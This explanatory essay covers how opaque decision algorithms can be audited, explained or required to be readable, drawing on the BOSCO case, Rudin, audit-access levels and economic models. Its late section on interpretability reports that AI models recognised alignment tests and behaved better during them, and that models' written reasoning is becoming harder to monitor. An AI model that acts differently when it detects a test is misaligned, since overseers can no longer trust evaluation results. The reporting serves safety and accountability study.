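In 2018 Civio asked the responsible ministry for BOSCO's specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. Civio received a description of what the program does and a list of typical applicants with the result each should get. A lower court thought these documents showed how BOSCO worked and that it worked correctly. But a specification only shows what the programmers meant to build, and the code may contain a mistake that isn't in the specification.

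On 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over BOSCO's code. The judges reasoned in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025) that the code is supposed to translate the legal rules into computer language, and that a functional explanation was not enough because only the code would let Civio check the translation exactly. They were also concerned that an automatic system repeats any error many times, that applicants get no reasons, and that no independent authority supervises such programs.

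The government had two main objections, and the court rejected both:

- **Copyright.** The court agreed that the state owns the copyright in BOSCO. But copyright mainly exists to reward creators and protect their investment, and the state wrote this program to perform a public duty. The government could limit any harm by making Civio promise confidentiality or restricting how it uses the code.
- **Security.** Government experts warned that releasing source code makes a program's weaknesses more dangerous. The court replied that this is true of all software, so accepting the argument would rule out access to any public program. Outside scrutiny can also help to find weaknesses, and Spain had already published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. BOSCO's code contains no applicants' personal data.

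The Tribunal Supremo seems to demand more than the CJEU did in CK's case because the two cases raised different questions. CK wanted to understand and contest one decision about herself, so an account of how different data would have changed the result might be enough. Civio wanted to know whether the program followed the law for everybody. The Spanish judges noted that the GDPR's duty to explain doesn't require disclosure of source code, though it doesn't exclude it.

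The judgment is of limited use against the lender. The court weighed the interests in one case about a public program that decides on a social benefit, and held only that transparency may sometimes require access to code. A private company with a trade secret would have a stronger objection. BOSCO also applies rules that people wrote, so a reader can compare its code with the regulation, which is impossible with a neural network's source code.

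### Tests that the company doesn't see coming

An organisation that knows it is being audited can give the auditor answers that do not reflect its ordinary conduct. The lender's regulator could use all three remedies for this problem.

The regulator can test a lender unannounced by having people apply through its ordinary website. Anti-discrimination groups have long tested nightclubs in a similar way, by sending pairs of people who differ only in skin colour to the door. Loans are harder to test this way because invented applicants have no credit history, and real applicants each have only one, which testers can't vary.

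The law can also limit outside tests. Using French law as their example, Le Merrer and colleagues warn that a judge may reject results if the auditor had no right to use the personal data behind them. Invented data avoids that problem but is weaker evidence. An auditor without permission may also be prosecuted. A regulator with the legal power to run such tests is therefore much better placed than a charity.

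The regulator can also use data from real cases, by taking a random sample of last year's applications and studying what happened to them. This is closer to the Volkswagen road tests, since the lender made those decisions in the ordinary course of business. But she can't choose the inputs. If nobody with 14 months at an address and no late payments applied, she won't learn how the lender treats such people.

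The lender could have rewritten its log, so the regulator should compare it with records the lender doesn't control, such as the letters its applicants received. If the log shows that an applicant scored 61 and was approved, but her letter shows that she scored 54 and was refused, the log is not reliable evidence. The regulator should also check that every letter has an entry in the log, because it is easier for the lender to delete a case it wants to hide than to fake a convincing entry.

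These remedies help the regulator test what the lender actually does without access to the model's internal workings. But she can't use them to find out why the lender does it, or to cover 3 trillion files.

### What should an auditor get to see?

The best-known case for giving auditors more comes from Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. When they wrote it, outside auditors of the most advanced AI systems mostly had only black-box access. The paper sorts access into levels:

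| Level of access | What the auditor gets | What a regulator could do with it at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Check whether one fewer late payment changes the decision |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities | See how close a language model came to answering "approve" |
| White-box | The weights, every intermediate calculation, and the ability to train the model further | Search efficiently for files where a tiny change reverses the decision |
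| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data and the company's own test results | Find out who set the cutoff at 60 and what the lender knew about its effects |

The first three levels concern the model itself, and each includes the one before. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an auditor could have all the weights but no documents, or the reverse. People who call for "opening the black box" often don't say which kind of access they mean.

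The argument for access to internals is mainly that it helps auditors find rare failures and rule them out. Black-box tests can't rule out a failure, even when the model passes all of them. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a chatbot tailors its answers to a user's politics. She could compare its answers to conservatives and liberals for weeks and find no difference. If she could also show that the model's internal calculations contain no trace of the user's politics, she would have stronger evidence that it doesn't tailor its answers. They admit that methods for reading internals are imperfect, and an auditor who finds no trace may have looked in the wrong way.

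Access to a system's internals also helps auditors diagnose problems. An auditor with black-box access cannot test the parts of a system separately, so she may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter added afterwards. In their view, black-box methods are also unreliable for explaining decisions, partly because changing an input doesn't always reveal what caused the output.

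An auditor can learn from documents and data where to look and who made the choices. If she learns that the people who labelled the training data were all from one city, she can test for the prejudices this might have caused. If the company's staff found a problem and its managers ignored it, she can't discover that from the model's weights. Casper and colleagues add that companies may take fewer risks if they know an auditor will read their records.

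In the lender's case, documents and data are probably more useful than the model's weights. A model with four inputs doesn't need sophisticated searches for hidden failures, and most of what a court wants to know about it concerns people's choices. The weights become more useful if the lender uses a large language model to read applicants' statements, because such a model can go wrong in far more ways.

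*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by contrast, treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system, works for any type of model, and carries less risk than stronger access. It also says the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. Volkswagen's laboratory results are a good reason to doubt that guarantee, which holds only if the auditor tests the same system that everyone else encounters, under the same conditions. The two papers don't really conflict, though, since Casper and colleagues also want auditors to test systems, but with more than black-box access.

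Companies object that auditors might leak their models or secrets. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors either run analyses on the company's computers without copying the weights or work in a secure room on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Contracts and professional rules could bind these auditors to secrecy, as they already do for financial auditors.

### Evaluators with staff access

Some AI companies now give outsiders far more access than they did in January 2024. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risks of its models. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, answered questions in writing and let it interview key employees. This was outside-the-box access, but only to material that Anthropic selected or was asked to provide.

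Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a six-person METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, but it can require the team to remove information in certain narrow categories. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help criminals, so it would rather let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

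This deals with several of these problems. People who work inside a company can watch a model during training, ask the staff why they made a choice, and notice if the company behaves differently when it expects a test. An obvious weakness is that the company decides who comes in. A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR.

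The staffing may improve, but the last objection is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Those examiners work for a public authority with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR can only publish. In Bovens's terms, METR can question the company and pass judgement, but somebody else has to impose any consequences. In September, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

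Under Article 74 of the AI Act, the lender's supervisor will have much less access to the lender than METR's six people have to Anthropic, but the lender can't end that access.

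## Should the law require models whose workings can be read?

Every method described so far takes the lender's choice of model as given. The law could instead restrict that choice by letting a lender refuse applicants only with a model whose steps from file to score a person can follow. Experts would then have less to reconstruct from outside, and some applicants wouldn't need an expert at all. But a readable model may be less accurate, and applicants would suffer some of the harm from its mistakes.

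### Three rules instead of 130 questions

The best-known case for readable models comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin, a computer scientist, calls it a myth that a model must lose accuracy to become readable. Her main example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS searched the Broward County data for a short list of rules and found this one:

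1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this list and COMPAS made both kinds of error at similar rates.

CORELS gives every possible list a penalty and looks for the lowest:

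penalty = share of past cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The weight λ sets how much accuracy CORELS will give up for a shorter list. Suppose λ is 0.01 and a three-rule list gets 34% of cases wrong, so its penalty is 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. If a fourth rule cuts the errors to 33.5%, the penalty rises to 0.335 + 0.04 = 0.375, and CORELS keeps the shorter list. Checking every list could take impractically long, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS rule out most of them without checking them. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

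A lender could use the same method. If its first rule were "refuse anyone with two or more late payments and debts above 8,000 euros", the applicant with the namesake could see at once that the stranger's entry had caused the refusal. She would still have to trust that the lender had applied the published rules, but she could check the result by hand.

Short lists also leave less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all 130-item questionnaires will contain an error. If the errors are independent, the share is about 73%, compared with about 3% for questionnaires with three entries.

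COMPAS may not be complicated. Rudin infers from its documentation that people could read the model if Northpointe disclosed it. A law that required readable models but let companies keep them secret would therefore not help someone like Loomis.

### What is wrong with explaining an opaque model?

Many companies would rather keep the opaque model and add a second, simpler one to explain it. Rudin objects that the two can't always agree, since a simpler model that always matched the original would make the original unnecessary. If they agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the person who receives it can't tell that it is wrong.

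Even a second model that agrees almost perfectly with the original may use different inputs. ProPublica's journalists fitted a simple statistical model that included race to the COMPAS scores, and concluded that race affected the scores. Rudin replies that COMPAS may never have used race, because age and criminal record are correlated with race. Rudin's objection doesn't affect ProPublica's table of error rates, which didn't depend on any explanation of COMPAS.

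Rudin's objection doesn't apply to a counterfactual query either. "With one late payment, your score would have been 61" reports a run of the real model, so it can't be unfaithful to it. She also complains that counterfactuals don't help people combine a score with facts that weren't in the model's input. For example, COMPAS scores don't account for how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves. She suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge with the three-rule list could see that the current charge isn't on it.

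### How much accuracy does a readable model lose?

Rudin's claim is mainly about data that already come as meaningful facts, such as ages, debts and previous arrests. She helped predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the methods differed by at most 1%. Readable models let the team notice and correct faults in the data, which improved the predictions much more than switching methods did.

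She writes that she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, though she allows that one could exist. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, share her low opinion of explanations added to opaque models but not her optimism about accuracy. They argue that choosing a readable model sometimes means accepting lower accuracy, in medicine and elsewhere, and that lawmakers should acknowledge this openly. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, prefers readable models even if they are somewhat less accurate, although he would normally give full details only to oversight bodies and not to the public.

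Even a small loss of accuracy affects many people. If a lender has 100,000 applicants a year and its readable model is one percentage point less accurate than an opaque one, it makes 1,000 more mistakes a year, including refusals of people who would have repaid.

Photographs and letters are the hardest case, since nobody can write a short set of readable rules about pixels. A lender that wants to use applicants' letters could still have a language model extract a few facts from each one, such as whether the applicant has a permanent job, and then use a readable scorecard to make the decision from those facts. The applicant could check the extracted facts against her letter, but the lender would lose any other useful information in it.

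Rudin proposes two possible laws. The first would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performed equally well. The second would allow black boxes but require organisations to report how accurate readable models were on the same task.

The first would be difficult to enforce. Rudin herself says that no single definition of interpretability fits every field, so a company could call a list of 200 rules readable. Someone would also have to choose the measure of performance, and the COMPAS dispute shows how much can depend on this choice. Companies that charge for each prediction would have no reason to look for a free three-rule alternative, although Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum to produce one.

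Rudin's second proposal is weaker but more practical, because the organisation with the data has to do the comparison. In an American discrimination case, the complainant may have to find a less harmful alternative model. Under this proposal, the lender would have to build a readable alternative itself and publish the result.

### France's limit on deciding by algorithm alone

French public authorities already face a rule that comes close to requiring readable models. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let them make more individual decisions by algorithm alone. It upheld the law because of several safeguards:

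- The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the authority must describe the algorithm's main characteristics to the person on request.
- If the authority can't do so without revealing certain secrets or harming interests that French law protects, it can't decide by that algorithm alone.
- The person can appeal to the authority, which must then decide without relying on the algorithm alone. A judge can also demand details of the algorithm.
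- The algorithm can't use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health.

The Council added that the authority must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it was applied to her. The authority therefore can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

That last condition wouldn't exclude a neural network like the lender's, whose weights were learned before the lender started using it and stay fixed until somebody replaces the model. Such a network doesn't revise its own rules while in use, and an authority could test and approve each new version. The authority would still have to explain the result "in detail". The Council didn't specify whether a set of counterfactuals would be detailed enough, or whether the authority would have to trace the calculation.

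The French rule is stricter than the GDPR about what happens when an explanation is impossible. In CK's case, the CJEU left courts to weigh trade secrets against her right to an explanation. A French authority that can't explain its algorithm must stop using it as the sole basis for decisions. But the authority can avoid the rule by giving an official the final decision, and an official who approves every recommendation adds very little protection.

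### Rules that anyone can read and nobody can justify

Suppose the lender adopts a readable list of rules that includes this one: "Refuse anyone with less than 18 months at their address who applies between midnight and five in the morning." The applicant can fully understand this rule. But even if such people do default more often, neither she nor a judge can tell whether it is a good reason to refuse her.

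*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes inscrutable models from nonintuitive rules. People can't understand an inscrutable model even when they can inspect it. A nonintuitive rule may be easy to understand, but it rests on a statistical pattern that people can't judge by common sense. The paper argues that credit law, the GDPR and most technical tools deal almost entirely with inscrutability, whereas the legal question is usually whether the basis for a decision was acceptable.

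People normally bridge that gap by intuition. For example, they object when they see race in a list of factors, but not when they see income. This works for obvious cases, but companies value machine learning partly because it finds patterns nobody would have thought of, and intuition can't assess those. Selbst and Barocas want rules based on such patterns to be justified with evidence about how people developed the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under.

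The three-rule list from Broward County has the same difficulty. Its first rule covers men aged 18 to 20 because that group fitted the local arrest records, which isn't a moral reason to treat a man of 20 differently from one of 21. But anyone can see that the rule uses sex. Loomis and the state of Wisconsin argued about how COMPAS used the defendant's sex and never found out. With a readable model, they could have started by arguing about whether that use was lawful.

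### Records and tests as an alternative

Kroll would focus on the development process rather than on explaining individual outputs. A system can explain a wrong output as plausibly as a right one, and people tend to trust answers from machines too readily, so an explanation can make a mistake more convincing.

Kroll would have the law require organisations to record and disclose their assumptions, their choices and their reasons for thinking the system is good enough. Engineers of safety-critical systems already write "assurance cases", documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended. A lender's assurance case might state how many people with a score of 60 it expects to default, show the tests behind that figure, and commit the lender to checking it again when the economy changes. Kroll compares a company that uses an inadequate system to a doctor who commits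 malpractice. The law can punish doctors for careless work, though nobody expects them to foresee every outcome.

That comparison depends on a standard of care. Medicine has had a long time to develop one, while the European standards for AI logs are still drafts. The lender also writes its own assurance case, so a regulator has to test the claims in it. And the applicant still needs to know why the lender refused her, which she may not learn from a good general record.

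American administrative law gives this approach some support. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in 2019 that the law generally requires agencies to give reasons for their actions, but not to disclose everything. They distinguish "fishbowl" transparency, which lets people see what an agency is doing, from "reasoned" transparency, which tells them why. An agency could provide reasoned transparency by explaining the goal it set for an algorithm, the data it used and how it tested the results. On this view, agencies can use machine learning lawfully without being able to trace every calculation.

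Courts could gradually raise the standard for explaining algorithms without a new statute. Deeks (2019) expects that if judges demand explainable AI as part of an agency's reasons, agency heads will insist on using it before anyone sues. In criminal sentencing, the judge uses the algorithm herself. She has her own motives for wanting to know how it works, because she has to give reasons for the sentence and may worry that a higher court will reverse it.

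### Can a good record replace an explanation?

Reliabilist philosophers think people can be justified in believing something because a reliable process produced it, even if they can't explain the process. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) applies this to algorithms, defining someone as justified in believing an output if it comes from an algorithm that produces true outputs most of the time. Evidence of reliability includes the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and scrutiny by a community of experts. Durán compares this to a microscope, which scientists trust because it follows the laws of optics, its users are properly trained, and other scientists can reject a bad observation.

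Durán doesn't think accuracy alone is enough to justify believing an algorithm's output. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that this doesn't justify believing that anyone is a criminal because of their face. He thinks making the network's workings readable wouldn't help, because knowing which features produced an output doesn't show that the output is true.

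The example also supports requiring readable models. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach people to spot misleading statistics, suspected that the network had mostly learned to detect smiles, since the non-criminals' photographs were more flattering. One feature it used was the curve of the mouth. An inspector who knew that would have had good reason to examine the photographs, however accurate the network appeared to be.

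Reliability describes a model's performance across all cases. A model that is right 95% of the time is wrong about one person in 20, and someone challenging a decision in court may be one of those people. She needs a way to show that the model got her case wrong, and its overall accuracy doesn't give her one. Reliability also doesn't settle whether a lender may lawfully use a postcode to predict default.

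### Should machines meet a higher standard than people?

A law requiring readable models would hold software to a stricter standard than people. A loan officer can give her reasons for a decision in a few sentences, and nobody asks what happened in her brain, even though she may be wrong about them.

People who oppose holding software to a stricter standard than humans conclude that it should give the kind of reasons people give each other, such as the main factor in a decision and why it counted. They worry that a stricter rule would keep out systems that decide better than people do. In 2018, by contrast, a House of Lords committee wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent forms of AI in certain safety-critical fields, even if those systems were less powerful and accurate.

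In 2022, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued for a double standard under which some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from humans. They applied the argument to automated transport.

The loan example suggests some reasons to hold a model to a stricter standard than a loan officer. One officer's prejudice affects the people she meets, and an applicant can try another branch, but a model used by the whole bank repeats the same mistake with everyone. People also know to look out for the usual human failings, whereas a network may react to a detail that no officer would notice.

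Software can also meet demands that a person can't. The lender can rerun its model with one late payment instead of two, but it can't return a loan officer to last year's state of mind to see whether changing one fact would have changed the decision. These differences justify requiring more of software than of people, though mostly more records and tests. An outcome test will reveal a mistake repeated across a whole bank, whether or not anyone can read the model.

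### Do people use readable models better?

In 2021 Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which 3,800 participants used a statistical model to estimate the prices of New York apartments. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, some saw how the model weighted each input and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two inputs or eight, and another group worked without a model.

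People who saw the workings of the two-input model were better at guessing what it would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely than the other groups. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as pricing a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms too high. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded these participants.

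Later experiments on adding explanations to a model's answers have had mixed results. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations did reduce blind trust when checking them took much less effort than solving the maze alone.

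So a legislator shouldn't assume that a loan officer will catch more errors if her screen shows the model's weights. The experiments are weaker evidence about courts, because an expert witness has weeks to study a model and is looking for a fault, while most participants made many quick judgements online. The maze studies suggest that readability helps when checking is easy, as it would be for an applicant with a list of three rules.

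### When is it better to allow a complex model?

Economists have asked whether a regulator should insist on simple models or allow complex ones and audit them. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess assume that a lender chooses a model to suit its own interests, which differ somewhat from the public's. They also assume that the regulator can absorb only limited information about the model, so she can fully understand a simple model but only part of a complex one.

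They find that restricting the lender to simple models is inefficient if two conditions hold: the best possible model is complex enough, and the lender's interests aren't too far from the public's. An invented example shows why. Suppose a readable model makes 40 wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants, and a complex one built in the public interest would make 30. The lender adjusts the complex model to suit itself, which adds more mistakes:

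| Model | Mistakes added by the lender | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 0 | 40 |
| Complex, lender's interests close to the public's | 5 | 35 |
| Complex, lender's interests far from the public's | 15 | 45 |
| The same, with an audit that prevents 10 of the added mistakes | 5 | 35 |

In the third row, the regulator should insist on the readable model unless she has an audit like the one in the fourth row. The type of audit matters because many explanation tools describe what affects a model's scores most on average, which might be income and debts. A postcode could have little effect on most scores and still cause most of the gap in scores between two ethnic groups. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess therefore favour audits aimed at the harm the regulator is worried about. When they applied their theory to consumer lending data, complex models with targeted audits did better than simple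 transparent ones for both the lender and the regulator.

Their result depends on the regulator having an audit that works, and firms may try to stop it working. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, model a firm that chooses how explainable to make its algorithm and how hard to try to comply with the law. It wants to minimise

*C*(*x*) + Ψ(*x*, *p*) + (1 − *p*) × *m* × η(*x*) × *F*

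Here *x* is the algorithm's explainability and *p* is the probability that it complies. The first term, *C*(*x*), is the cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it would naturally be. The second, Ψ(*x*, *p*), is the cost of complying, which falls as explainability rises because the firm can find its own faults more easily. The rest is the expected fine, which is the product of the probability of misconduct, the probability *m* of an audit, the probability η(*x*) that an audit detects the misconduct, and the fine *F*.

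Suppose the probability of misconduct is 10%, the probability of an audit is 20%, and the fine is 1 million euros. If an audit of an explainable algorithm detects misconduct half the time, the expected fine is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 euros. If an audit of an obscure algorithm detects it only 20% of the time, the expected fine is 4,000 euros. The firm therefore does better by making its algorithm harder to understand, unless explainability saves it at least 6,000 euros in other costs.

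Requiring firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are could help or hurt, depending on how the regulator responds. She might reward explainable firms with fewer audits because they are more likely to comply. She might instead audit them more because she is more likely to find violations, which Lambin and Raizonville call "regulatory opportunism". If this opportunism or the incentive to hide is strong enough, they suggest either leaving firms alone or setting a minimum standard of explainability.

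The paper is purely theoretical and assumes that the firm pays only if the regulator proves misconduct. The EU's new Product Liability Directive weakens that assumption for injuries, because a court can presume a defect when complexity makes proof too difficult. Under that rule, the maker of the insulin pump gains less from an obscure model. A minimum standard could have a similar effect on lenders. It might require only that a regulator's targeted audits work on the model, not that people can read all of it.

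### Reading large models in late 2026

A law that required people to follow every step of a large language model would currently amount to a ban on using one. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break such models down into understandable parts and describe how those parts produce behaviour, but a complete account has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team has had more success translating parts of a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses such tools in its monitoring, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering by December 2025, according to its post *A Pragmatic Vision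 for Interpretability*.

One reason for Anthropic's change is that a model's answers and written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, a lender that asks its language model to justify a refusal will learn less from the answer as models improve.

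Partial access to a model's internals can already expose a misleading test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests. The model had become better at recognising tests, which Volkswagen's engine software could also do. When researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%, even though the method only partly removed the model's awareness of the test.

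Newer tools are designed to read concepts directly from a model's internal activity. Anthropic's "Jacobian lens" measures how small changes in a model's internal numbers affect its later output, averages these effects over many passages of text, and uses the averages to translate the numbers into words. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present preliminary work on a version that leaves out the noisiest measurements and more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Another tool translates internal activity into whole descriptions. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent research, checks on Claude Opus 4.6 using this tool revealed that the model had identified the situation as a test, though it hadn't written so.

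Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding whole networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In one kind of image model, ordinary design changes made at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, whereas earlier researchers had found almost none that were. Even if the hypothesis is correct, knowing what each neuron responds to is only part of explaining a decision that depends on many of them.

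For the lender's regulator, these tools are most useful for finding leads. If a lens shows the word "mosque" while the model reads an applicant's statement, she knows which counterfactual query to try. The query is much better evidence because it tests whether the idea changed the decision, while the lens shows only that the model represented it. She also needs more than black-box access to use a lens.

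### Which decisions need a readable model?

The strongest reasons for requiring a readable model apply when little accuracy is at stake and the person has nowhere else to go. That makes a single rule for all high-stakes decisions hard to defend. A more selective law might look like this:

| Decision | What the law could demand | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A benefit with conditions set by law, as in the BOSCO case | Readable code | People can compare the code with the law, and readability costs no accuracy |
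| A public authority decides by a trained model alone | A readable model, or an official who really decides | The person can't go to another authority |
| Bail, sentencing or credit, based on a few recorded facts | A readable model, unless the organisation proves that an opaque one is clearly better | Rudin's examples suggest that the difference is often small |
| Diagnosis from a medical scan | Thorough tests, monitoring and records | A less accurate model could harm patients |
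| A language model reads statements or gathers evidence | Records, repeated runs and outcome tests, with access to the internals for auditors | Nobody can yet read the whole model |

The option in the third row puts the burden of proof on the organisation. It combines Rudin's first proposal with the work required by her second. The lender would have to build a good readable model, test it and the opaque model on applicants whose data was not used to train either, and report errors for different groups as well as overall. A regulator should fix in advance how large an improvement would justify opacity, or lenders will argue that any improvement is enough.

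The lender in the example uses only four inputs, so it would probably struggle to show that it needs a neural network. A lender with hundreds of inputs might succeed, but it would then have to give the regulator the records and targeted audits that make an opaque model tolerable. Either lender would have to tell applicants what counted against them.
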